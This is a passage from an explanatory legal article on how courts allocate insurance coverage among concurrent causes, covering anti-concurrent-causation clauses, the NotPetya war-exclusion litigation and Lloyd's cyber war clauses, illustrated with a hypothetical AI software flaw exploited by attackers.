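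An insurer can have to pay defense costs even when most of the claims fall under an exclusion. In *McCarthy v St Paul* (2007), an Australian case that the UK Supreme Court cites with approval, 39 claimants sued a law firm, and a fraud exclusion removed cover for 36 of the claims. The insurer still had to pay for defending the other three, including any work that also helped defend the 36. This rule could save the software firm a lot of money, since 2,000 deployers might sue it.

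### The same attack under each rule

The retailer's policy covers software failure and excludes cyberattacks. Another business might have the reverse, a cyber policy that covers attacks but excludes flaws in AI software. This is how each would probably fare if nothing else in the policy settled the matter:

| Default rule | Flaw covered, attack excluded | Attack covered, flaw excluded |
|---|---|---|
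| Efficient proximate cause, read as the cause that started the chain | Pays, because the flaw came first | Does not pay |
| Efficient proximate cause, read as the most important cause | Depends on the judge or jury | Depends on the judge or jury |
| One covered concurrent cause is enough | Pays | Pays |
| English rule, if the causes are about equally effective | Does not pay | Does not pay |

Two deployers with the same policy and the same $5 million loss could therefore get opposite results if different laws govern their contracts. If all 2,000 deployers had the retailer's policy, their insurers would owe either $10 billion or nothing, depending on the rule.

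The software firm's position in California is less clear than the table suggests. In *Partridge*, the court reasoned that the man who filed the trigger would still have been covered if a friend had been driving. The attackers are in the friend's position, so the firm could argue that its own carelessness makes it liable regardless of who exploited the flaw. But *Garvey* limits the rule to independent acts of negligence. The attackers acted deliberately, and their attack depended on the flaw, whereas the rough driving did not depend on the hair trigger.

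The English result also changes if the policy does not mention attacks. The case then resembles *The Miss Jay Jay*, and the insurer pays in full. Similarly, if a covered cause and an AI failure together cause a loss, the policy's silence about AI failures should not defeat the claim in England, because silence is not an exclusion.

### Can courts choose the dominant cause consistently?

Knutsen argues that the existing rules produce unpredictable results and expensive disputes, and that they do the most harm after a disaster that affects many policyholders at once. He traces part of the problem to lawyers borrowing ideas about causation from tort law. In the retailer's case, a jury might call the attack the dominant cause because criminals deserve more blame than programmers, although blame has no bearing on a first-party claim.

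Swisher (2007), in *Causation Requirements in Tort and Insurance Law Practice*, ranks causation among the "most misunderstood" ideas in the law, and quotes a Virginia judge who in 1928 called proximate cause "deep and muddy water". Swisher nevertheless believes that lawyers can learn to work with it, and offers them guidelines. The judges in *Garvey v. State Farm Fire and Casualty Co* wrote four separate opinions. One said that lower courts had applied *Sabella* and *Partridge* inconsistently, and proposed asking whether one cause had set the other in motion.

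The UK Supreme Court is more optimistic. It denies that judges choose a proximate cause by "unguided gut feeling", because they can ask whether an event made the loss inevitable in the ordinary course of things. That question helps with the retailer's claim, although two judges could still weigh the same evidence differently. Lawyers could call security experts to say how quickly criminals usually find and exploit a flaw of this kind. If it usually takes only days, the flaw looks like the torpedo. If the flaw was so obscure that only an exceptionally skilled group could have used it, the attack looks more important.

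Knutsen would replace the search for a dominant cause with two rules. If each cause did separate damage, the court should divide the loss. For example, if wind, rain and hail damage a house in turn and the policy excludes only hail, the insurer would pay for the wind and rain damage. If the causes produced one indivisible loss, the insurer should pay all of it as long as the policy covers at least one of the causes. So if the flaw corrupted some of the retailer's data before any attacker arrived, the insurer would pay only for that data. But it would pay in full for an outage that required both the flaw and the attack.

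This would be easier to predict, and it would favor policyholders in most large AI losses, which tend to be indivisible. Knutsen also wants to stop insurers from contracting out of the two rules, hoping they would then write clearer policies. Insurers might instead raise prices or stop selling cover to businesses exposed to the excluded cause.

### Many causes, none of them necessary

All these disputes involve two or three causes, each of which was necessary for the loss. In *Arch*, the UK Supreme Court considered a loss with many thousands of causes, almost none of which made any difference alone.

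In March 2020 the British government closed much of the economy because of COVID-19. Many small firms had policies that covered business interruption following a case of a notifiable disease within a certain distance of the premises, often 25 miles. The Financial Conduct Authority, a regulator, brought a test case against eight insurers to find out whether they had to pay.

The insurers relied on the "but for" test. They argued that the government would probably have closed any given business even if there had been no cases within 25 miles, because it was responding to the outbreak across the whole country. The court accepted this as fact. But about 20 circles with a radius of 25 miles would cover England. If the insurers were right, the cases in any one circle would not count as a cause of the closures, even though the cases in all the circles together caused them.

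The court gave the example of 20 people who push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No single push was necessary or sufficient, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody caused the bus to fall. The court likewise treated each COVID-19 case as a separate and equally effective cause of the government's measures. A business therefore only had to show that the government was responding to cases that included at least one inside its circle.

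As a fallback, the insurers proposed comparing the number of cases inside the circle with the number outside. The cases outside would nearly always outnumber those inside. The court replied that nothing in the policies indicated what share inside the circle would be enough, such as 30 or 40 percent. The comparison would also have given insurers the benefit of an exclusion they had not written, for cases outside the circle.

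This reasoning could matter if a supplier reacts to a widespread attack. Suppose the software firm responds to the 2,000 intrusions by switching off its product everywhere for a week. The retailer has a policy that covers lost income when a supplier suspends its service following an intrusion into the retailer's systems. The firm would have suspended the service even if the attackers had missed the retailer, so under a "but for" test the retailer's claim would fail, as would similar claims by the other 1,999 deployers. Under *Arch*, the intrusion into the retailer's systems could count as one of 2,000 equal causes, in which case the insurer would have to pay.

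The insurer might then argue that the retailer would have lost its sales anyway, because the attack had also shut down its customers' banks. *Arch* gives the retailer some support here too. The court considered a restaurant that had to close while the public was under stay-at-home orders. The insurer could not refuse to pay on the ground that the restaurant would have had no customers even if open.

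Courts have since extended *Arch* to other policy wordings. In *Corbin & King v AXA* (2022), the High Court applied similar reasoning to restaurants whose policy covered closures due to a danger within one mile. In 2024 the Court of Appeal did the same for policies covering disease at the business's own premises, in a group of cases involving the London International Exhibition Centre.

But treating several events as causes of one loss can also help insurers. *Allianz v University of Exeter* (2023) concerned a bomb that a German aircraft dropped in 1942. Builders found it, and experts detonated it in 2021, damaging student residences. The Court of Appeal decided that the dropping and the detonation were both proximate causes of the damage. The policy excluded losses occasioned by war, so under *Wayne Tank* the insurer owed nothing. A software flaw can also lie dormant until someone triggers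 it, and an insurer that has excluded such flaws could make the same argument.

### Thousands of AI agents

AI agents could produce a loss even more like the bus example. For instance, 10,000 agents working for hundreds of companies could respond to the same glitch by resending payments, and the extra traffic could bring down a payment network for a day. Removing any one agent would not prevent the outage. If a shop's policy covered income lost because of a malfunction in an agent from one named supplier, and 50 of the 10,000 agents came from that supplier, a court that followed *Arch* might decide that those 50 were enough for the shop to recover its whole loss.

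The main objection is that *Arch* interpreted particular disease clauses. The court relied on the common knowledge that infectious diseases spread, so the parties must have expected an outbreak to extend beyond the radius the policy covered. It also noted that the insurers had sold these policies mainly to small businesses, often with low limits. One policy capped payment at £100,000 for any one loss. A judge might be less willing to assume that an insurer meant to pay tens of millions because one supplier's agents contributed trivially to a loss.

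The objection is right about the method but should not be taken too far. The court said its conclusion did not depend on whether a clause used "following", "arising from" or "as a result of", and that nothing in the concept of causation prevents one small event among many from being a proximate cause. It mattered more that each policy insured against individual cases of disease. A policy that covers "any malfunction" of an agent is fairly close to this. One that covers "a failure of the payment network caused by" the supplier would give the shop a weaker argument.

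An AI case may also differ on its facts. The government treated all COVID-19 cases alike, but one badly designed agent could send a million requests while another sends three. The court refused to weigh the causes partly because nobody could divide the loss between them, and it left open whether weighing might be appropriate where the loss could be divided. Good logs might show that the first few hundred agents slowed the network for an hour and that others crashed it later. The insurer could then ask to pay only for the first hour.

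The supplier's liability insurer could also argue that the supplier is not liable at all. The court in *Arch* did not decide that question, but it quoted the scholar Richard Wright, who says people generally agree that tort law should not hold trivial contributors liable.

American courts do not have to follow *Arch*, and an American jury would struggle to find a predominant cause among 10,000 small ones. In Florida, that difficulty might help the shop. Under *Sebo*, if a court cannot identify an efficient proximate cause, the policy can cover the whole loss as long as one cause is covered.

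## Can an insurer contract out of these causation rules?

The causation rules described so far are defaults, and most American states that have considered the question let insurers replace them by contract. Insurers do this with an anti-concurrent-causation clause, which excludes a loss if an excluded cause contributed to it at all, regardless of the other causes or the order in which they occurred. Suppose the online retailer's policy attaches this clause to its exclusion for cyberattacks. If a court enforces the clause, the insurer owes nothing for the outage because the attack contributed to it, even if the flaw mattered more.

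### What the words do

A typical clause, from the homeowner's policy in the Mississippi Supreme Court's *Margaret Corban v. United Services Automobile Association* (2009), excluded loss "caused directly or indirectly" by certain events, "regardless of any other cause or event contributing concurrently or in any sequence". "Indirectly" means that the excluded event need not be the nearest cause. "Regardless of any other cause" stops a court from comparing the causes, and "in any sequence" makes their order irrelevant, so the retailer could not rely on the flaw having come first.

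An excluded cause can defeat a claim even if it contributed only a small part of the damage. Adjusters International's *Concurrent Causation* describes a 2008 Colorado case in which a public building's roof collapsed after a record snowfall. The jury attributed 90 percent of the damage to the weight of the snow, which the policy covered, and 10 percent to other circumstances, some of them excluded. The Colorado Court of Appeals ruled that the insurer did not have to pay.

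The insurer State Farm has used a different, "but for" test, which excludes a loss that "would not have occurred in the absence of" an excluded event. The difference could matter when a loss has thousands of causes. In the earlier example, 10,000 AI agents brought down a payment network, and 50 of them came from one supplier. If a shop's policy excluded malfunctions in that supplier's agents, the usual clause could bar the whole claim because the 50 agents contributed. State Farm's wording might exclude nothing, because the network would have failed without those 50.

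### Why insurers adopted it

After *Partridge*, courts applying California law began to let property owners recover whenever one cause of their loss was covered. Adjusters International gives the example of an insurer that had to pay despite an earth movement exclusion because somebody had installed a drain badly. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, responded by rewriting its property forms. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cited *Garvey* in *Leonard v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co* (2007) to explain that insurers feared a major catastrophe could bankrupt them if they had to pay for losses they had never meant to cover.

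Insurers kept the clause even after *Garvey* ended the generous rule. In property policies, it usually applies to the exclusions for earth movement, flood, governmental action and war, according to Thamann (2016) in the trade magazine *Claims*. There are some exceptions, such as the standard ISO form's coverage of fire damage when an earthquake starts the fire.

### Wind and water

Most of the leading cases are about hurricanes, because American homeowners' policies generally cover wind and exclude flood. Paul and Julie Leonard lived less than 200 yards from the sea in Pascagoula, Mississippi. In August 2005, Hurricane Katrina damaged their roof and garage and flooded their ground floor with five feet of water. They had no flood insurance, and Paul testified that his insurance agent had told him he did not need it.

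The Leonards estimated their total damage at over $130,000, including about $47,000 from wind. Their insurer, Nationwide, paid $1,661. The trial judge awarded them only $1,228, but he also held that the clause was ambiguous and unenforceable, so Nationwide appealed.

The Fifth Circuit enforced the clause. It divided hurricane damage into damage from wind alone, from water alone, and from both, and held that the policy covered only the first. For example, if wind tears off a roof and rain comes in, the insurer pays. But if the sea then floods the same rooms, the court said, the clause excludes the loss, so the policyholder could lose coverage even for the earlier rain damage.

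Mississippi's Supreme Court had not settled the point, so the federal judges had to predict how it would rule. Two years later, in *Corban*, the state court partly disagreed with them. The Corbans had claimed about $1.6 million after Katrina. Their flood policy paid its full $350,000, and their homeowner's insurer, USAA, paid less than $84,000. USAA blamed most of the damage on flooding, while the Corbans' experts argued that the wind had destroyed the house before the water arrived.

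The Mississippi Supreme Court reasoned that a loss happens when something damages the property. The owner's right to payment arises then, and a later flood cannot take it away. The court would apply the clause only if wind and water had struck together and caused the same loss. USAA had accepted much of this. It gave the example of a carpet soaked by rainwater and later destroyed by the sea, and agreed that it would owe the cost of drying and cleaning the carpet, but not of replacing it. Nationwide, which joined the case to support the clause, objected that an insurer would then be paying to clean a carpet that no longer existed.

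*Corban* seems closer to the clause's wording, because a flood cannot contribute to damage that has already happened. But it gives "in any sequence" little effect. It is also less clear what the court would decide if one cause followed another and together they produced a single loss. *Leonard* cites a Missouri case of this kind, *TNT Speed & Sport Center v. American States* (1997), in which a vandal removed sandbags from a levee and the Mississippi River flooded a go-kart track. The policy covered vandalism but excluded floods, and the clause barred coverage.

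*JAW The Pointe v. Lexington* (2015) concerned an apartment complex in Galveston, Texas, that Hurricane Ike had damaged with both wind and flood. The owner could separate the wind damage from the flood damage, but could not divide the consequences between them. *Texas Supreme Court Interprets Concurrent-Causation-Clause in Insurance Policy* (Shehane, 2015) explains that a city ordinance imposed current standards on any complex whose damage reached 50 percent of its market value. The owner had to demolish and rebuild. The policy covered the cost of obeying such ordinances only if it also covered the damage that triggered them.

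According to an article on JD Supra, the insurer had paid for the wind damage it could identify separately. But the Texas Supreme Court held that the clause excluded the cost of complying with the ordinance, because the flood had helped to trigger the ordinance. MDJW's *Texas Supreme Court Tackles Concurrent Causation and Upholds Exclusion* (2015) reports that the court refused to reinstate a $3.7 million verdict for the owner.

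*Arch* and *JAW* both involved a public authority reacting to many causes at once. In *Arch*, one covered cause among thousands was enough to require the insurer to pay, whereas in *JAW*, one excluded cause was enough for the insurer to refuse. This difference could matter if the software firm in the running example switched off its product everywhere in response to a mixture of crashes and intrusions.

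### Where the clause may not work

Laughlin's *The Efficient Proximate Cause Doctrine* (2021) finds that most states that have taken a position enforce the clause, but it cites a treatise in which 22 of 43 jurisdictions had no definite view. Alabama's *State Farm v. Slade* (1999) is a leading decision for enforcement. Homeowners blamed cracks in their walls on lightning, which had allegedly brought down a retaining wall and shifted the soil. Their policy covered lightning but excluded earth movement. The Alabama Supreme Court enforced the exclusion and said that regulating policy wording was a job for the state's insurance commissioner.

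Courts that enforce the clause still read it closely. *Update on Superstorm Sandy and the Inevitable Issues with Concurrent Causation* (Rosenberg and Stalker, 2020) describes a Pennsylvania fabric wholesaler that lost its stock when drains backed up during a flood. The main policy contained the clause and excluded water from drains, but an endorsement (an addition to the policy) covered it. The court found the combination ambiguous and ruled for the wholesaler. An insurer that sells AI cover as an endorsement without rewriting its old exclusions could face the same problem.

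Three states refuse to let the clause override the efficient proximate cause rule, under which the predominant cause decides, and a fourth used to:

- **California** refuses because of a statute. Section 530 of its Insurance Code makes an insurer liable when a covered peril was the proximate cause of the loss. In *Vardanyan v. Amco* (2015), a policy covered the collapse of a building if it was "caused only by" certain perils. The state's Court of Appeal said the insurer could not use the word "only" to escape the rule.
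- **Washington** refuses because of its case law. In *Safeco v. Hirschmann* (1989), rain and wind caused a landslide that damaged a house. The policy excluded earth movement in any sequence with a covered peril, but the court held that the exclusion applied only if earth movement was the efficient proximate cause. *Xia*, the water heater case, extended this approach to liability insurance.
- **West Virginia** refuses because of what policyholders reasonably expect. In the Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia's *Murray v. State Farm Fire and Casualty Company* (1998), boulders had fallen onto houses from the wall of an abandoned quarry. The owners blamed the people who had cut and neglected the wall, and State Farm blamed a landslide. The court left a jury to decide which cause predominated.
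- **North Dakota** now allows the clause. After a flood in 1997, the city of Grand Forks shut down sewer stations, and sewage backed up into 22 buildings at the University of North Dakota. In the North Dakota Supreme Court's *Western National Mutual Ins. Co. v. UND* (2002), the university won about $3.4 million despite the clause. The legislature then changed the law. Section 26.1-32-03 of the North Dakota Century Code (2026) provides that an insurer "may contract out of the efficient proximate cause doctrine".

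Laughlin's 2021 survey still lists North Dakota among the states that refuse, apparently because Laughlin missed the amendment. The legislature also narrowed the default rule, so the doctrine now applies only to "separate, distinct, and totally unrelated causes" (section 26.1-32-01 of the same code, 2026). A flaw and an attack that exploits it are not totally unrelated, so the retailer might be unable to use the doctrine in North Dakota even if its policy lacked the clause.

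West Virginia's protection may also be weaker for businesses than for homeowners. *Murray* applied the reasonable-expectations doctrine only after finding the policy ambiguous. The court stressed that such policies are offered on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, and a large software firm that negotiated its policy could hardly claim that.

### Dividing the retailer's $5 million

A hurricane can take off a roof without flooding the house, but the retailer's outage would not have happened without both the flaw and the attack. The clause could therefore remove more cover in an AI case than it usually does after a storm.

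Now suppose that the faulty update also does some damage by itself. On Monday it stops the retailer's checkout, costing $1 million in sales, and corrupts a customer database that will cost $1 million to repair. On Wednesday, before anyone has repaired the database, the attackers use the flaw to encrypt it and shut everything down, which costs another $3 million. The policy covers software failure and excludes cyberattacks, with the clause. This is how the claim might go:

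| Approach | Monday's lost sales ($1 million) | Database, damaged twice ($1 million) | Wednesday's outage ($3 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause enforced, as in *Leonard* | Pays | Probably does not pay | Does not pay |
| Clause enforced, as in *Corban* | Pays | Pays | Probably does not pay |
| Clause not enforced, and the most important cause decides (California) | Pays | Pays | Depends on the jury |
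| Clause not enforced, and the cause that started the chain decides (Washington) | Pays | Pays | Probably pays |

The retailer would receive $1 million under the first approach and $5 million under the last. If all 2,000 deployers had the same policy and the same pattern of losses, their insurers would owe between $2 billion and $10 billion. *Corban* leaves some doubt about the outage, because the flaw existed before the attack. A court would probably treat the flaw and the attack as concurrent, since the flaw was still there when the attackers used it.

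Separating the damage requires evidence, and the burden of proof again depends on the type of policy. In *Corban*, the house had all-risk cover, and USAA conceded that it would have to pay if nobody could tell what had caused the damage. The furniture had named-peril cover, so the same uncertainty would have defeated the owners' claim for it. A retailer without logs from Monday might therefore recover its loss under an all-risk policy but not under a named-peril one.

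Even in a state that ignores the clause, the insurer could argue that there was only one cause. Laughlin describes an Iowa case in which a squirrel climbed onto a city's electrical equipment and set off an arc that damaged the equipment. The policy excluded arcing, but the city argued that the squirrel had caused the damage. The Iowa Supreme Court reasoned that there was only one cause because the squirrel had done no independent damage, such as gnawing through a line. California courts have reasoned similarly about a pipe that broke and then leaked. An insurer could likewise say that a security flaw is harmless until somebody exploits it. The retailer would have a good answer if the flaw had already caused trouble on Monday, but not otherwise.

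Insurers that cover the same loss under the same state's law can also end up in different positions. *National Union Fire Insurance Company of Pittsburgh, PA v. Westlake Chemical Corporation* (2025), a case in the Intermediate Court of Appeals of West Virginia, concerned a newly repaired railroad tank car that ruptured and released about 90 tons of chlorine at a chemical plant. The owner claimed about $279 million from twelve insurers, under policies governed by Georgia law. All the policies excluded pollution, except for some pollution that followed covered damage. National Union's policy also excluded losses that pollutants had "contributed to or made worse".

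According to Insurance Business' *Westlake battles insurers over $278 million chlorine spill coverage*, the court held that the exception preserved cover under the other policies, but that National Union's extra exclusion barred cover under its own policy. A company that buys insurance from several insurers therefore needs to compare their wording on contributing causes.

### Should courts enforce it?

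Insurers mainly argue that they calculate premiums on the assumption that certain losses are excluded. In many states, a regulator also reviews their policy wording. After *Leonard*, Nationwide argued that the trial judge's approach could have made it pay for "losses for which premium had never been collected", according to PropertyCasualty360's *Anti-Concurrent Causation Language Upheld by 5th Circuit Court of Appeals* (2007).

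Insurers also warn that they may leave a market if they cannot limit their exposure. At a North Dakota Legislative Assembly (2003) hearing on the bill that reversed *Western National*, a representative of the state's insurers testified that they had incurred about $3.50 in losses for every dollar of premium in 2001. He said companies had stopped selling policies in the state as a result. But the court ruled in 2002, so its decision cannot explain those losses.

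Policyholders object that the clause removes cover for complicated losses, when they may need it most. *Murray* quotes a California court's warning that an insurer can nearly always find some excluded cause that contributed to the loss, which would turn an "all-risk" policy into a "no-risk" one. Corporate Counsel's *Anti-Concurrent Causation Clauses Can Erase Your Property Coverage* (2008) calls the clause a "mega exclusion" that most buyers do not notice. Laughlin compares it to giving a buyer a warranty and then disclaiming it in the small print, which American sales law generally does not allow. In *Slade*, the Alabama court answered that nobody can reasonably expect cover that a clear exclusion removes.

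Property Insurance Coverage Law's *Fifth Circuit Got It Wrong* adds that people who buy separate policies for wind and flood could end up with no cover at all. The Corbans' flood policy paid in full, but a deployer could be left without cover if it had one policy that covers attacks and excludes AI flaws, and another that does the reverse. If both policies had the clause, both insurers could refuse to pay for an outage that each policy seemed to cover.

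The pricing argument is strongest for events that hit many policyholders at once. In *Murray*, the court explained that insurers exclude earthquakes and floods because one event can cause more losses than premiums can cover. It saw no such danger in a single quarry wall. An attack on 2,000 businesses is much more like an earthquake. The policyholders' argument is stronger when the excluded cause was minor, as in the Colorado roof collapse. That argument will become more important as businesses add AI to their ordinary software, because an AI exclusion with this clause could apply to losses in which AI played only a small part.

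### Liability and cyber policies

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often the clause appears in liability or cyber policies. Coverage Opinions' *Using Concurrent Causation To Find Liability Coverage* (2021) treats it as mainly a feature of property insurance. Exceptions include the pollution exclusion in *Xia*, which applied whatever else had caused the injury. Liability insurers more often rely on the phrase "arising out of", which can be nearly as broad.

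Without such wording, a liability insurer may have to pay under a rule like the one in *Partridge*. According to the North Dakota Supreme Court's *New opinion* (2020) summary of *North Star v. Ackerman*, a liability policy provides cover when a covered risk and an excluded risk both contribute to an accident. So without the clause, the software firm's liability policy might pay for an injury even though a deployer's property policy excluded the damage from the same attack.

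Deployers would probably claim for their own losses on their cyber policies first, so they should check whether any exclusion in those policies, especially the war exclusion, contains the clause. When a cyberattack hit the drug company Merck in 2017, the war exclusion in its property insurance contained the clause.

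## What did the NotPetya cases decide about war exclusions?

Merck's insurers refused to pay for the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack because they believed Russia was behind it. They were probably right, but they lost in court because their exclusion applied only to military action. Insurers have since written new exclusions for cyberattacks by states. These could decide many of the claims in the running example, since the attackers who hit the 2,000 deployers may have been working for a state.

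### How an accounting update shut down a drug company

The NotPetya malware, like the attack in the example, arrived through a routine software update. Merck and other companies in Ukraine used a program called M.E.Doc to send invoices and tax data to the Ukrainian government. According to *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), a decision of New Jersey's Appellate Division, intruders broke into the developer's systems before mid-April 2017 and hid backdoors in its updates. Merck's server in Ukraine downloaded the updates automatically. On June 27, NotPetya began encrypting data and spreading through Merck's global network. It infected about 10,000 computers within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in total.

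NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, and some victims paid. But no key existed to unlock their data, according to *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, an analysis for insurers by the law firm Kennedys. The malware spread to at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it infected the country's largest oil producer.

K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023) puts Merck's claim at more than $1.4 billion. Merck claimed under its property insurance, 26 all-risk policies in three layers with total limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. The policies expressly treated corrupted data and software as physical damage, so Merck had little trouble showing a covered loss, and the dispute moved to the exclusions.

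### What the courts decided

The policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. The insurers' consultant, Kroll, concluded that people working for Russia had very likely organized the attack. The United States and several allies blamed Russia in early 2018. In October 2020 a US grand jury indicted six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks. Merck still disputed Russia's responsibility and argued that NotPetya was ransomware.

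No court ever settled who was responsible for NotPetya. In December 2021 the trial judge in Merck's case ruled that the war exclusion did not apply, regardless of who was behind the attack. Insurers had long known that states carried out cyberattacks but had kept virtually the same wording for many years, so Merck could reasonably assume that the exclusion concerned only "traditional forms of warfare".

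Many of the insurers settled with Merck during the litigation. Eight insurers appealed, with about $699 million still in dispute, just under 40 percent of Merck's total cover. They conceded that "warlike" might not describe NotPetya and relied on "hostile", which they said included any government action motivated by ill will or a desire to harm.

In May 2023 the Appellate Division rejected this reading. Courts must interpret exclusions narrowly, and the judges held that this one required military action. An attack on a company that supplied accounting software to civilian customers did not qualify, even if a government had ordered it.

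The judges in *Merck* supported this conclusion with older cases. In one, a military flare drifted onto a milk plant near Saigon and burned it down, and the exclusion applied because the flare was part of a military operation. In another, two merchant ships in a wartime convoy collided because of bad navigation. The court held that the collision was not a war loss, even though the ships were sailing together only because of the war. The judges in *Merck* thought that NotPetya, like the collision, was too weakly linked to military action for the exclusion to apply.

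The remaining insurers took the case to the New Jersey Supreme Court but settled on undisclosed terms in January 2024, shortly before the hearing. The appeal ruling therefore still stands as precedent in New Jersey, but courts elsewhere don't have to follow it.

Mondelez, the maker of Oreo cookies, had a similar dispute. It claimed more than $100 million from its insurer, Zurich, for damage from NotPetya, and Zurich relied on an exclusion for hostile or warlike action. Mondelez sued in Illinois in 2018. They settled in October 2022, during the trial, so the court did not rule on the exclusion.

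### Why the anti-concurrent-causation clause made no difference

A clause in Merck's policies, quoted by Kennedys, excluded losses from hostile or warlike action even if other causes contributed "concurrently or in any other sequence". Such a clause helps an insurer only if it can show that an excluded cause contributed to the loss. The courts decided that NotPetya was not a hostile or warlike action, so the clause did not apply.

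A stronger argument for the insurers might start from the fighting in eastern Ukraine, which began in 2014. If that fighting was a warlike action by Russia, and NotPetya was part of the same campaign, the clause could matter a great deal. The Appellate Division described the attack as "wholly outside the context of any armed conflict or military objective". This seems to be the weakest part of its opinion, because US prosecutors had charged Russian military officers over the attack and the White House had called NotPetya part of an effort to destabilize Ukraine. The ruling is easier to defend as a narrow reading of the exclusion than as an account of what Russia was doing.

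### The insurers' criticism

Kennedys thinks the trial ruling was wrong. It points out that the exclusion does not contain the word "traditional", and that it does not contain "bombs", "airplanes" or "rockets" either, yet nobody would conclude that it fails to cover them. Kennedys also objects that nearly all the cases the judge relied on predated the internet. Another law firm, DAC Beachcroft, calls the trial judgment "sparsely reasoned" in *Merck prevails on war clause appeal* (2023).

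These are good objections to the trial ruling, but they apply less to the appeal ruling. The appeal judges focused on whether the action was military, and a cyberattack can be. They declined to say which cyberattacks the old exclusion might cover. An insurer could still invoke the exclusion if an army disabled a power grid with malware during an invasion.

Kennedys' objection about the word "hostile" is harder to answer, because if a hostile action has to be military, the word adds little to "warlike". But the insurers' reading would also lead to odd results. Under it, a government spy who damaged a door while breaking into a factory would trigger a war exclusion.

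Kennedys also warns that a cyberwar could produce losses too large for the insurance market, and that insurers cannot reliably model them. That is a good reason to write a clear exclusion, but a weaker reason to read an unclear one broadly after a loss.

### The new cyber war clauses

Much of the rewriting happened at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups of investors called syndicates sell insurance. In November 2021, before the Merck trial ruling, the Lloyd's Market Association published four model exclusions for cyber policies, including *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*. In August 2022 Lloyd's told its syndicates to deal with state-backed attacks in all standalone cyber policies. The requirement took effect on March 31, 2023, amid what Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Cyber War Exclusions* (2023) calls "chaos and confusion".

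The association had revised its clauses that January. The strictest, the Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023), excludes any loss arising from a cyber operation, which it defines as one carried out by a state, at its direction or under its control. The most common in 2023 was the revised *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*. It excludes three kinds of loss:

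- loss arising directly or indirectly from a war, meaning an armed conflict that involves physical force
- loss arising from a state's cyber operation that is part of a war or of the immediate preparation for one
- loss arising from a state's cyber operation that turns a country into an "impacted state".

A country is an impacted state if the operation has had "a major detrimental impact" on its security or defense, or on its functioning because an essential service, such as banking, health care or a utility, has broken down. If a state's attack falls below this threshold and is unrelated to a war, No. 4 leaves it covered. The third exclusion also has an exception for computers outside the impacted state.

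Under No. 4, the exception would have protected most of Merck's claim even if NotPetya had made Ukraine an impacted state, because most of Merck's computers were outside Ukraine. But the exception does not apply to attacks that are part of a war, so the outcome could have depended on whether NotPetya was part of the fighting in eastern Ukraine. The New Jersey judges dealt with that question in half a sentence.

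Some insurers did offer cover for companies in that position. *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024), a bulletin from Lloyd's chief underwriting officer, sorted the clauses in use into seven types, one of which covered wartime cyberattacks on victims outside the warring countries. Lloyd's barred that type from January 2025, although a syndicate can still sell such cover as a separate, clearly labeled product. Turk explains that Lloyd's worries about these attacks because they may be intended to disrupt a whole country, so a single attack could lead to claims on a great many policies.

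Insurers outside Lloyd's do not have to follow its rules. DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024) reports that some syndicates considered the 2022 requirement uncompetitive for that reason. However, the idea has spread to Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, whose *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) defines an impacted state in almost the same words.

### The 2026 change to general liability policies

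ISO, which drafts standard American insurance forms, has made a smaller change. Its revised war endorsement for CGL policies has a proposed start date of January 1, 2026, and insurers that use the CGL form must attach it. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2025), the only change from the old exclusion is an added sentence that applies it regardless of the means used, "including, but not limited to, cyber means".

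That sentence addresses the Merck trial judge's objection that the insurers should have mentioned cyberattacks, but not the appeal judges' objections. The exclusion still requires a war, an insurrection or a "warlike action by a military force", and it does not contain the word "hostile". If the patient in the running example sued the software firm, the firm's CGL insurer would need to prove more than a foreign intelligence agency's involvement.

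No court appears to have ruled yet on the Lloyd's clauses or the new ISO sentence. The Lloyd's Market Association declines to advise on whether its clauses will work. It says the answer depends partly on which law governs the policy. The best guidance comes from two English disputes arising from Russia's invasion of Ukraine, neither of which involved a cyberattack.

### War or a business decision?

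When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian airlines were flying aircraft leased from foreign companies. The lessors demanded the aircraft back but did not get most of them, so they claimed on their insurance. Their policies had two parts, usually from different insurers. One part covered war risks, including seizure by a government, and the other covered all other risks.

*Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2025) summarizes the resulting High Court judgment, which concerned 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines insured for more than $4.5 billion. The all-risks insurers would have to pay if the airlines had kept the aircraft for commercial reasons, and the war risks insurers would have to pay if the Russian government was the cause. After a five-month trial, Mr Justice Butcher decided that the cause was the government's ban on exporting aircraft,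 which took effect on March 10, 2022, so the war risks insurers had to pay.

4 Pump Court (2025), a set of barristers' chambers, lists his reasons. By then nobody could expect a quick end to the war, so the ban would last. It was meant to stop the aircraft from leaving and was the official, binding step that replaced interim measures. Russian airlines would be expected to obey an authoritarian government whether or not they also wanted to keep the aircraft.

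The last reason could matter for cyberattacks that serve two purposes. Suppose a foreign government orders a criminal gang to attack the 2,000 deployers, and the gang would have done it for the ransom alone. A court might still treat the order as the proximate cause, despite the gang's own motive. But the comparison with an airline that must obey the law is imperfect, because a gang can more easily refuse a government's order.

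AerCap, the largest aircraft lessor, recovered about $1 billion less because its losses were attributed to war. According to the law firm Stewarts, AerCap's all-risks cover went up to the full value of its aircraft, while its war cover had a total limit of $1.2 billion. Claims Journal (2026) reports that AerCap sought roughly $2 billion under the all-risks part and won just over $1 billion under the war part. A company that deploys AI and has separate policies for cyber losses and state attacks could also recover less if its loss is attributed to a state attack and that policy has the lower limit.

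The judge also held war insurers liable where their cover had ended before March 10, because the ban followed naturally from steps the government took while the policies were in force. Hackers often wait between breaking in and doing damage, as they did with M.E.Doc, so an insurer that cancels cover in the meantime might face a similar argument.

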